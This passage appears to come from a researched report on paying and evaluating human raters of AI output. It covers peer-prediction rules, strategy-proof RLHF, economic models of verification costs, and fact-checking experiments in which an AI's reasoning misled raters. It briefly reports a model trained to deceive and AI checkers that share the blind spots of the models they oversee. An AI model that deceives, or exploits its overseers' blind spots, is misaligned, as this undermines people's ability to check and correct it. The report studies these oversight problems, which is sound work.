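Suppose 30% of contributors prefer reply B, but the average prediction was 20%. Each contributor who prefers B gets ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41 for their answer. The other 70% prefer A, and the average prediction for A was 80%, so each of them gets ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13. Contributors can expect to score better by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers B expects B to be more popular than the rest of the group thinks, even if she expects most people to prefer A.

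In theory, this removes the penalty for dissent that paying for agreement creates. But the theorem assumes that people share the same starting beliefs and update them by the laws of probability. It also needs many respondents, and developers often collect only a handful of judgments per item. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a later version for small groups pays the most when everyone blindly gives the same answer. The formula is also hard to explain to contributors. Lehmann (2024), reviewing such mechanisms, suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

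Contributors may also have no settled opinion to report, in which case paying them to be honest cannot recover one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In existing data, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

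### Payment by marginal contribution

A buyer could also pay for marginal value, as the data-as-labor proposal suggests. The method that would give two translators $50 each for the same correction, by averaging over the orders in which they could have arrived, comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. Contributor i receives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

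where n is the number of contributors, S runs over every group that excludes i, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. If Ana's data alone raises a test score by 4 points, Ben's alone also by 4, and both together by 6, then Ana adds 4 when she comes first and 2 when she comes second. Her Shapley value is 3 points, and so is Ben's.

The payments always add up to the total gain, and contributors who add the same amount to every group receive the same pay. But the rule does not by itself encourage honesty. If Ben opens a second account and submits his data twice, the two accounts together receive 3.33 points and Ana's share falls to 2.67, although the model is no better. A contributor who knows the test can also submit whatever data raises the score.

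The calculation also takes a lot of computation. With 20 contributors there are over a million possible groups, and each would need its own trained model, so in practice a buyer would estimate the values from a sample of groups. Liu and colleagues consider it infeasible to judge language-model annotators by the finished model's performance, because developers mix data from many human and AI sources.

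### When contributors copy an AI

Dasgupta and Ghosh could assume in 2013 that a rater who made no effort was guessing. Today such a rater can paste the question into a chatbot, as some crowd workers do. Suppose the chatbot is right 88% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. As before, yes and no are equally common and careful raters are right 75% of the time.

| Payment rule | Two careful raters | Two raters who copy the same AI |
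|---|---|---|
| Bonus for 14 of 20 gold questions | 79% pass | 99% pass |
| Agreement | 62.5% | 100% |
| Peer prediction, average payment | $0.34 | $0.53 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, average score | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Gold questions that the AI gets wrong | 75% correct | 0% correct |

Copying the AI earns the most under every rule except the last, and it takes almost no effort. Raters don't need to coordinate to benefit from it. If the AI's errors are independent of people's, a lone copier agrees with a careful rater 69% of the time, more often than another careful rater would, so honest work is no longer an equilibrium under the agreement rule or Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

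A rater who copies the AI's answers is right 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a careful rater, but the buyer could have collected those answers itself for very little money. The buyer needs a person to help with the 12% that the AI gets wrong. Over 100 items, a careful rater disagrees with the AI on about 31, including 9 of its 12 errors, so an expert could check those 31 items instead of all 100. A rater who copies the AI under review rubber-stamps its work, approving every answer whether it is right or wrong.

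The last row of the table optimistically assumes that people find these items no harder than the others. It also shows a problem with choosing gold questions automatically. Liu and colleagues select the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the datasets they tried, the model matched the human answer on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. Such questions can catch people who guess, but usually not people who copy a good AI's answers.

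### Paying for what the AI misses

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. The buyer first has an AI answer the questions, then groups the questions by the AI's answers. Within each group, a contributor gains a point for agreeing with a peer on the same question and loses one for agreeing across two different questions. If two people copy the buyer's AI answers exactly, they agree equally often in both cases and score 0. In the example above, the careful pair agrees 62.5% of the time on the same question and 57.2% across different ones, so they score 0.053, which is now higher than the score for copying.

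How well this works depends on the kind of cheating. Zhang and colleagues prove a strong guarantee that covers even people who work out an answer and then blend it with the AI's. The proof assumes that the buyer's AI answers account for nearly all the similarity between contributors' AI answers, which did not hold on real data. A weaker theorem covers people who copy the AI or guess on some questions. Its assumption generally held when the buyer used the same model as the copiers.

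The researchers then took real people's comparisons of AI answers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. Given one real worker and one cheater, their rule ranked the real worker higher about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a similar rule without the AI adjustment and 65% for plain agreement. This tested how well the rule detects cheaters, but not how workers respond to being paid under it. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and stronger models may leave less for human raters to add.

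The careful pair's score of 0.053 would fall to 0.005 if the AI were right 99% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this kind of problem is general. The paper studies contributors who review an AI's answers and can correct its errors. In its simplest example, effort e runs from 0 to 1, costs the contributor e²/2, and equals the chance of catching an error. If the AI errs with probability p and the buyer pays R for each correct final answer, the contributor chooses e = R × p. An effort of 0.8 costs the contributor 0.32, but to get it the buyer must offer 6.67 per correct answer when the AI errs 12% of the time, and 80 when it errs 1% of the time.

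More elaborate payment formulas do not solve the problem, because Yin and colleagues' theorem covers any payment that rises with accuracy and depends on nothing else, including ordinary gold questions and checks for agreement. If the buyer cannot fine contributors, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare.

Their solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the buyer replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one and pays a bonus b if the contributor corrects it. In the same example, effort becomes ρ × b, whatever the AI's real error rate. Planting errors in 10% of tasks and paying a bonus of 8 produces an effort of 0.8, at an expected cost of 0.64 per task. To create the errors, the buyer can alter good answers or reuse AI mistakes that people have already corrected. In experiments, the full method, which also chose which items to label, reduced the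 budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. These experiments used simulated workers who behaved as the theory assumes.

Real contributors might find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones, and would then earn the bonus while still missing the mistakes that matter. They could also run each item through a second chatbot, which would catch many planted errors without any human effort. Reusing real mistakes helps with the first problem, but somebody has to find those mistakes first, and the buyer may have none to reuse for work that no available person can check.

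Peer prediction might also replace human raters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

They used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive. This recovered most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. However, their theorems do not cover collusion. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake without colluding, and shared mistakes can earn points just as copied answers can.

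### Contributors who want to steer the model

So far, this section has assumed that contributors care only about pay and effort. Some, such as employees who rate answers about their own company's products, may also care what the model learns. A training method is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a method that lets a labeler gain by misreporting her preferences. In concrete terms, suppose one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The method adds up the labelers' values, so A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her reported value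 for A drops to 0 and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and the other labeler loses 0.5.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can provably make the result almost arbitrarily bad. A strategy-proof method would prevent this, but with k labelers, any such method in the general setting achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. That would be one fortieth for a workforce the size of InstructGPT's. The proof relies on a classic result in voting theory that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

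Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature, then takes the median across labelers. If five labelers report values of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 for a feature, the median is 4. Changing the 9 to 100 raises the average from 4.6 to 22.8 but leaves the median at 4. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons.

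Contributors can also exaggerate their preferences in ordinary RLHF. In the Bradley-Terry model, a contributor with a mild preference for A might pick it 73% of the time across similar pairs. If she picks A every time, the reward model learns a stronger preference than she has. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators who understand how a developer combines their answers can have reasons to misreport.

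In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that two methods remove contributors' incentive to exaggerate their preferences. The developer can hold a separate vote on each request, or pick a contributor at random for each request and follow that person's choice. Both methods use only the direction of a preference, so contributors gain nothing by overstating its strength. But 90 people who slightly prefer one answer can then outweigh 10 people whom it seriously harms. In their model, ordinary RLHF gives the same protection only in the limiting case where contributors always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference.

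These theorems assume that a fixed list of features captures what people value. Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated the effects of several methods using the real preferences of 2,387 annotators. Choosing a contributor at random lost only a limited share of total welfare, but both this method and RLHF left some annotators worse off than a model that answered at random. They did not test whether annotators would lie. Someone like Katya, who did not know whose model she was training, would have found it hard to plan how to manipulate it.

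Rules that protect against manipulation can also make honest dissent less effective. If four labelers miss a dangerous error and a fifth reports it, the fifth's report doesn't change the median or majority vote, just as a lone liar's wouldn't. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a rule that gives truthful workers more influence or pay over time. Such a rule could help a reliable dissenter, provided the buyer can eventually find out who was right.

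## Economic models of human work as AI improves

A payment rule is useful only if a company has already decided that a person's judgment is worth buying. Economists have modelled that decision for single firms and for whole economies. They disagree about what people will do once AI is very capable, mostly because they assume different things about which tasks AI can take over.

### When a human check is worth buying

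A firm gains from a human judgment when

cost of an error × reduction in the probability of error > hourly wage × hours taken

Suppose a firm uses AI to summarise commercial leases, and an error in a typical summary costs the firm $2,000. The AI makes an error in 10% of summaries, and a reviewer catches 80% of these. Review therefore lowers the chance of an error by 8 percentage points, which is worth $160 per summary. A reviewer who earns $100 an hour and takes half an hour costs $50, so the firm should pay for the check. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the check is worth only $32 and the firm should stop paying for it, even though the reviewer still catches 80% of errors.

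Suppose an error costs $500 on half of the leases, $2,000 on 45% and $20,000 on the remaining 5%. As the AI improves, the firm also finds many more customers.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries a year | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Leases worth checking | Typical and large | Large only |
| Summaries checked | 50,000 (50%) | 100,000 (5%) |
| Spending on reviewers | $2.5 million | $5 million |
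| Errors that reach clients | 6,000 | 38,400 |

Spending on people doubles while the share of output they check falls from half to a twentieth. More errors reach clients in total, but no client is worse off. A typical summary still has a 2% chance of containing an error, even though people no longer review it, and the other summaries have improved.

The drop in the share checked is therefore not alarming in itself, but it carries a risk, because the firm needs to know the AI's error rate to apply the rule and learns that rate by checking. The firm could track the rate by reviewing a random 1,000 of the unchecked summaries, which would cost $50,000, or 1% of the review budget. Reviewers would find about 16 errors if the error rate were still 2%, and about 40 if it had risen to 5%. A small workforce can monitor the average quality of a very large output in this way, but it will probably miss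 rare but disastrous errors. A mistake that affects one summary in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

A judgment used for training can be worth far more than a check, because it affects many outputs. If a lawyer's rubric lowers the error rate by 0.01 percentage points across 2 million summaries a year, it prevents 200 errors, which saves $430,000 at an average cost of $2,150 per error. This helps explain why developers will pay experts so much, but the firm only needs to buy the rubric once.

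### Cheap execution and expensive verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They give each task i a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

c_A(i) = H_i / [K_C × (A + K_IP)]

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

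In the first equation, H_i measures how complex the task is, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private data, such as labels written by experts. This cost falls as computing power and data grow. In the second, w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's accumulated experience, and t(i) is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. A compiler reveals a coding error in milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was a mistake. The formula includes the cost of the whole wait because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known.

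Verification gets cheaper if experts gain experience or if results become clear sooner, but both happen more slowly than computing power grows. Greater expertise may not even lower the cost, since an expert who needs half the time but charges three times the rate costs 50% more per check.

A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it when c_H is below a budget B. Catalini and colleagues then define

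m_A = share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate

m_H = share of tasks that are cheap enough to verify

Δm = m_A − m_H, the *measurability gap*

s_v = share of tasks that are both, the *verifiable share*

In an example with 100 tasks ranked from easiest to hardest to automate, verification costs rise in proportion to rank. Initially, AI can do the first 40 tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify the first 50. The gap, automated tasks minus verifiable tasks, is −10 points, and people can check everything that firms automate. More computing power then raises the number of automated tasks to 80. The gap becomes 30 points, so firms can automate 30 tasks whose results nobody can afford to check. If experts then lose a fifth of their experience, verification costs rise by a quarter. People can now afford to verify only 40 tasks, which leaves 40 automated tasks unchecked.

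The gap can be misleading when the two rankings differ. If AI can do 50 of 100 tasks and people can verify only the other 50, the gap is zero but nobody can check any of the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from tasks cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, measured as m_A − s_v.

They expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the damage. Their measure of the damage is

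X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of AI labor, τ is the degree to which the AI does what people intended, and s_v here means the verifiable share of the work that firms have actually given to AI. With 1,000 units of AI labor, τ = 0.9 and half the work verifiable, 50 units go to output that looks useful and isn't. If AI labor doubles and the verifiable share drops to 40%, the figure rises to 120.

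One remedy they propose is to make firms liable for more of the harm, which raises the budget for verification. The lease firm stopped checking typical summaries because an error cost it only $2,000. Suppose each error also costs the client $3,000, and the law makes the firm pay that too. A check is then worth $80 to the firm, which should start buying them again. This change would add 900,000 checks a year.

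### Fewer juniors and self-replacing experts

Catalini and colleagues describe two ways in which automation could wear down the supply of people able to verify. The first, which they call the Missing Junior Loop, is that people become experts by doing routine work, and routine work is what firms automate first. In the simpler version of their model, experience changes over time according to

dS/dt = T_m + T_sim − d × S

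where T_m is the share of time people spend on work that AI could learn to do, T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d. With values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 a year, it settles at 5. If automation cuts T_m to 0.1, it eventually falls to 2, and each check costs two and a half times as much.

This happens slowly, and experience is still at 3.8 five years after the change. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money at once, but the shortage of experts comes years later, perhaps at a different firm. Simulated practice could make up the difference, but somebody would have to pay for it, and it would have to take up 40% of people's time instead of 10%.

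Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This supports the claim that firms hire fewer trainees, but not the claim that the next generation will be worse at checking, which experiments on skill loss would have to test. The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from checking AI output. If a junior lawyer learns half as much from correcting an AI's lease as from drafting one, the decline in checking ability will be smaller than the model predicts.

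The second mechanism, the Codifier's Curse, affects people who are already experts. Knowledge grows according to

dK/dt = δ × K × (T_nm + T_m) + β × T_nm

Here K is the total stock of public knowledge and private data, and T_nm is time spent on work that nobody can yet reduce to a metric, including steering and verifying AI. The first term is ordinary research. The second is knowledge that companies extract as experts label, correct and grade, and β measures how much of it the companies capture. Suppose a task costs $60 to automate and a person does it for $50. If experts' corrections raise K by half, the cost of automating the task falls to $40 and the person loses the work.

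Experts have a reason to sell their knowledge even if they expect it to help automate their work. Others have similar knowledge, so an expert who refuses loses the fee and barely delays automation. Collective refusal, through something like Posner and Weyl's data unions, might work better.

Mercor is more optimistic about the same process, and expects people to do each task once and then teach it to an AI, so that human work shifts from repetition to teaching. Mercor has a commercial interest in this forecast because it makes its money by recruiting the teachers, but the forecast could still be right if new tasks keep appearing fast enough. For example, if a law office's 20 employees spend 40,000 hours a year on leases, and each new type of lease takes 20 hours to do and teach, the office would need 2,000 new types a year to keep everyone busy. With 100 new types, it would need one employee,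 and that employee may be enough for the whole industry if every law office can buy the same AI.

### Whether checking has to take human time

These predictions depend on verification staying tied to human time. Catalini and colleagues partly build this into their definitions. When a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes a set of tests, they reclassify it as execution, which AI can do. Human verification is then whatever checking is left over, so it is human by definition. How much will be left over is an empirical question and can't be derived from the equations.

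Firms can also use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues expect them to try this because it costs so little, but warn that a model and its checker may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. A human reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 20. An AI checker that shares some of the model's blind spots misses 40 of the errors and catches 90% of the other 60, so it leaves 46. A manager who audits the result with a similar AI would also miss those 40, conclude that only 6 errors were left, and think the checker was better than the person. Catalini and colleagues assume this effect is large, but they don't measure it. A checker that makes different mistakes from the model, or a proof that a simple program can verify, would avoid much of the problem.

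The length of the tasks AI can complete gives an idea of how much there is to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

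Specialists who could review such work are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, or about $300 an hour. At that rate, a person would charge $8,100 to do a 27-hour task, while the cost of reviewing an AI's attempt would depend on how long the review took.

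| Review time, as a share of the time to do the task | Hours | Cost of one review | Review cost per successful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.35 | $405 | $810 |
| 25% | 6.75 | $2,025 | $4,050 |
| 100% | 27 | $8,100 | $16,200 |

The last column is double the one before it because half the attempts fail, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. On these assumptions, using the AI saves money only if a review takes less than half as long as the task, and computing costs lower that limit further.

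If the trend continues for a year, the time horizon will reach about 270 hours. A review that takes 5% as long as the task would then take nearly two working days and cost about $4,000. To keep the review at 1.35 hours, reviewers would have to check AI work ten times faster than they do now. If better tools make that possible, the central assumption of Catalini and colleagues is wrong. Otherwise, firms will have to spend more on each review or check less of the work.

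METR could measure these long time horizons partly because the tasks have checkable answers, so nobody needs to spend days judging each attempt. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checkers need these skills, so the results support Catalini and colleagues for now. But the newest models' evaluation designs are "borderline above the bar" by METR's standards, and a year ago models were clearly below it.

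The time horizons themselves are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and the cheapest review in the table could cost from about $180 to $930.

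AI also does less well on the real work that companies give it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that task lengths estimated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those of the tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time inside the company. Part of that difference may come from assignments that nobody could have completed.

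Shorter time horizons give people more opportunities to steer an AI. During a 27-hour project, an AI that can be trusted with half an hour of work at a time has to return to a person 54 times, while one that can do the whole project returns once, with far more to review.

### Having work

The argument from comparative advantage is that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 lease summaries or check 50 in an hour of computing, while a person can write one or check two in an hour. In the time each check takes, the AI could have written two summaries and the person only half of one, so it makes sense for the person to check and the AI to write.

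Comparative advantage gives people useful work, but whether they can live on the pay depends on the price of computing. The two checks the person makes in an hour save a twenty-fifth of an hour of computing. If computing costs $5 an hour, that saving is worth 20 cents, and no firm will pay more than that for an hour of the person's time. If computing is so scarce that it costs $5,000 an hour, the same work is worth $200.

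Even where people and AI work well together, paid hours may fall. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. A firm that wanted the same results would need about 45% less human time. Its total hours would rise only if it wanted more than about 1.8 times as many results.

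### Being paid well

People have a better chance of high pay when they do a task that the rest of the work depends on. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study this in *O-Ring Automation*, which builds on the O-ring theory in economics, named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the quality of a product is found by multiplying the quality of each step, so one bad step can ruin the product.

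A product worth $1,000 if all five steps in making it succeed has an expected value of $590 when each step succeeds 90% of the time. If AI takes over four steps and performs each with 99% reliability, the expected value rises to $865. Raising the reliability of the person's remaining step from 90% to 95% then adds $48, compared with $33 before automation. Gans and Goldfarb point out that the person can also use the time saved to do the remaining step better. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's income.

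The same multiplication makes automating the last human step more valuable. Replacing a person who is 95% reliable with an AI that is 99% reliable would have added $26 before the other steps were automated, and adds $38 afterwards. Workers can earn high pay for a bottleneck task only until AI can do it too.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers what happens when AI can do all the tasks that growth depends on, called bottleneck tasks. As Catalini and colleagues summarise it, growth then depends on computing power, and wages move towards the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker's skill. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI, but their share of the economy approaches zero. For example, if an economy grows from $100 to $10,000 while total wages rise from $60 to $80, workers as a group earn more, but their share falls from 60% to 0.8%. Some workers could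 still lose most of their income, because the result is only about total wages.

Catalini and colleagues reply that the economy would be worse off without people, because large amounts of unverified AI work would waste its resources. Their main disagreement with Restrepo is about whether AI will learn to do verification too. Restrepo assumes that AI eventually removes every bottleneck, while they assume that at least verification will remain one.

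### Steering

A person can have well-paid work without any influence over AI. Catalini and colleagues expect some people to earn money by *underwriting* AI output, which means accepting responsibility if it goes wrong. A firm might pay an engineer $500 to sign off a design because the signature satisfies an insurer, even if the engineer approves it without checking it. The engineer's judgment would then be worth nothing by the rule at the start of this section.

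OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It describes decisions inside the company, and contributors may have no part in them. It leaves open how well those people can judge the work that agents bring them.

A company may not listen to a contributor even if her work is valuable to it. For example, a red-teamer might find a flaw that has a 5% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and fixing it might delay a launch at a cost of $10 million. The expected harm is $25 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the company would have to pay for only a fifth of the harm, its own expected loss is $5 million, and it saves money by launching on time. Doubling the red-teamer's pay would not change that calculation, but making the company liable for more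 than 40% of the harm would make the delay worthwhile for the company too.

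## Experiments on whether people can still judge AI output

The lease example in the last section assumed a reviewer who catches 80% of an AI's errors. Researchers can test assumptions like this by marking AI output as right or wrong, then counting how many of the errors other people miss. Most of these experiments have used short tasks, such as checking one sentence or choosing between two proposals.

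Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better.

Arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose an AI answers 88 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer overrules ten of its answers at random. On average she corrects 1.2 errors and spoils 8.8 good answers, so accuracy falls to 80.4%. She can improve on the AI only by overruling answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, so she needs some idea of which those are.

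### Giving people the AI's hardest cases

One solution is to let the AI point them out. Jain and colleagues tried this with the Google DeepMind fact-checking model whose audit is described above. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

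The AI splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, writes a short argument about each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs give the verdict "accurate", the AI's confidence is 60%.

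The researchers also paid 475 people from Prolific to check the sentences without AI help. They had screened these people for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of each sentence's five or six raters and 87.7% for the AI.

On those figures alone, a developer would have no reason to pay the raters. But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low, and people's accuracy fell less. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The size of the gain follows from a simple formula:

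gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

People supplied 280 of the 1,918 final labels (14.6%). They were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so using their labels instead of the AI's raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (14.6% of the 10.8-point difference).

The formula does not include people's accuracy on the other sentences, so they can be less accurate than the AI overall and still be worth paying. However, the AI's confidence has to be related to its accuracy. If it had been unrelated, the 280 sentences would have been a random sample, on which people would have scored about 80.6% and the AI 87.7%. Sending those sentences to people would then have lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

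A gain of 1.6 points means about 30 more sentences labeled correctly. The developer needs about 1,540 ratings to get them, which would take about 61 hours at the study's average speed. That is two hours of paid work for each extra correct label, though the hardest sentences probably take longer than average. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the cost of an error, as it did for the leases.

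By the same formula, these raters would make the results worse if a better AI were right on 75% of its least confident cases. If its accuracy on those cases stayed at 60.5% but they made up only 5% of the total, the raters would add about half a point. The AI in this study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model, so its specific scores are weak evidence about current systems.

This way of dividing the work leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. The AI made about 236 errors on the whole set, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were in sentences where the AI was confident, which no person would have seen, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. A developer would still need people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many were wrong.

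Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This probably overstates the gain slightly, although several nearby cut-offs worked too.

### How an AI's explanation can mislead

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the hard sentences. The AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, so its help might easily have made their judgments worse. The researchers divided Prolific raters into ten groups. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine each saw a different selection from the AI's output.

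The AI was right about 60.5% of the 280 sentences and wrong about the rest, so each group's average conceals two quite different results.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

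(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it when it was wrong and did about 16 points worse. The AI was wrong often enough on these sentences that the harm cancelled most of the benefit, and the small overall improvement was not statistically significant. Of the nine groups, only the one that saw just search results and quotes did significantly better overall than the unassisted raters.

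When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence score caused a statistically significant loss, but showing the verdict alone did not. The result for the confidence score is odd, because the AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. People still deferred to the AI even though the screen described such scores as low.

Showing both the reasoning and the quotes may make a verdict seem finished. The reasoning uses the quotes to argue for one answer, and a rater who checks it step by step is likely to reach the same answer. Quotes without reasoning leave the rater to draw the conclusion. They can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, since the AI may have found the right page and misread it.

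How the researchers chose what to display could have made this worse. They took the runs that gave the most common verdict and showed raters the one that a reward model trained on human preferences scored highest. So when that verdict was wrong, raters saw the explanation for it that the reward model predicted people would like best.

Carelessness does not seem to be the only cause. Raters in every assisted group spent longer on each sentence than unassisted raters did. The researchers had also warned them, in the instructions and again on the screen, that the AI could be misleading.

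Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters who could earn the bonus scored 67.1%, compared with 61.4% for those who could not, so they seem to have tried harder on difficult cases. But the bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Typical accuracy on the hardest sentences was below 70%, so some raters may have thought 80% was out of reach. The payment rules in incentive theory also assume that a contributor who wants to be accurate knows how, but a rater may try her best and still find a wrong explanation convincing.

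### What changed with practice

To see how much the quotes could add to the combined system, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw them. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. By the formula, that is a gain of 14.6% of 24 points, or about 3.5 points. The measured accuracy for the whole set was 91.3%. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were in the sentences that people never saw.

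The quotes should not be credited with the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues had opened this round to people who had taken part before, and those people were getting better at the job. Unassisted individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. Majority votes from these more practised raters, with no AI help, brought the combined system to 90.3%, so practice might account for about half of the rise.

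By then the assistance no longer helped. On the hard sentences, practised raters who saw search results and quotes did no better than those who saw nothing. Those who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for people working alone.

One likely reason is that the AI found sources that beginners did not yet know how to find. Someone who has checked hundreds of sentences can find good sources herself, so the AI's quotes help her less, while its mistaken arguments can still mislead her. Another possible reason is that weaker raters dropped out between rounds. The researchers did not follow a fixed group of people, so it's hard to say how much any one person learned.

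The cheapest improvement for a developer here may be to keep experienced raters. That conflicts with the way much of this work is organised, since a contributor whose project lasts two days, as Katya's did, has no time to improve. The comparison also favours people more than real life would, because the AI stayed the same while they practised.

### Critics and debates

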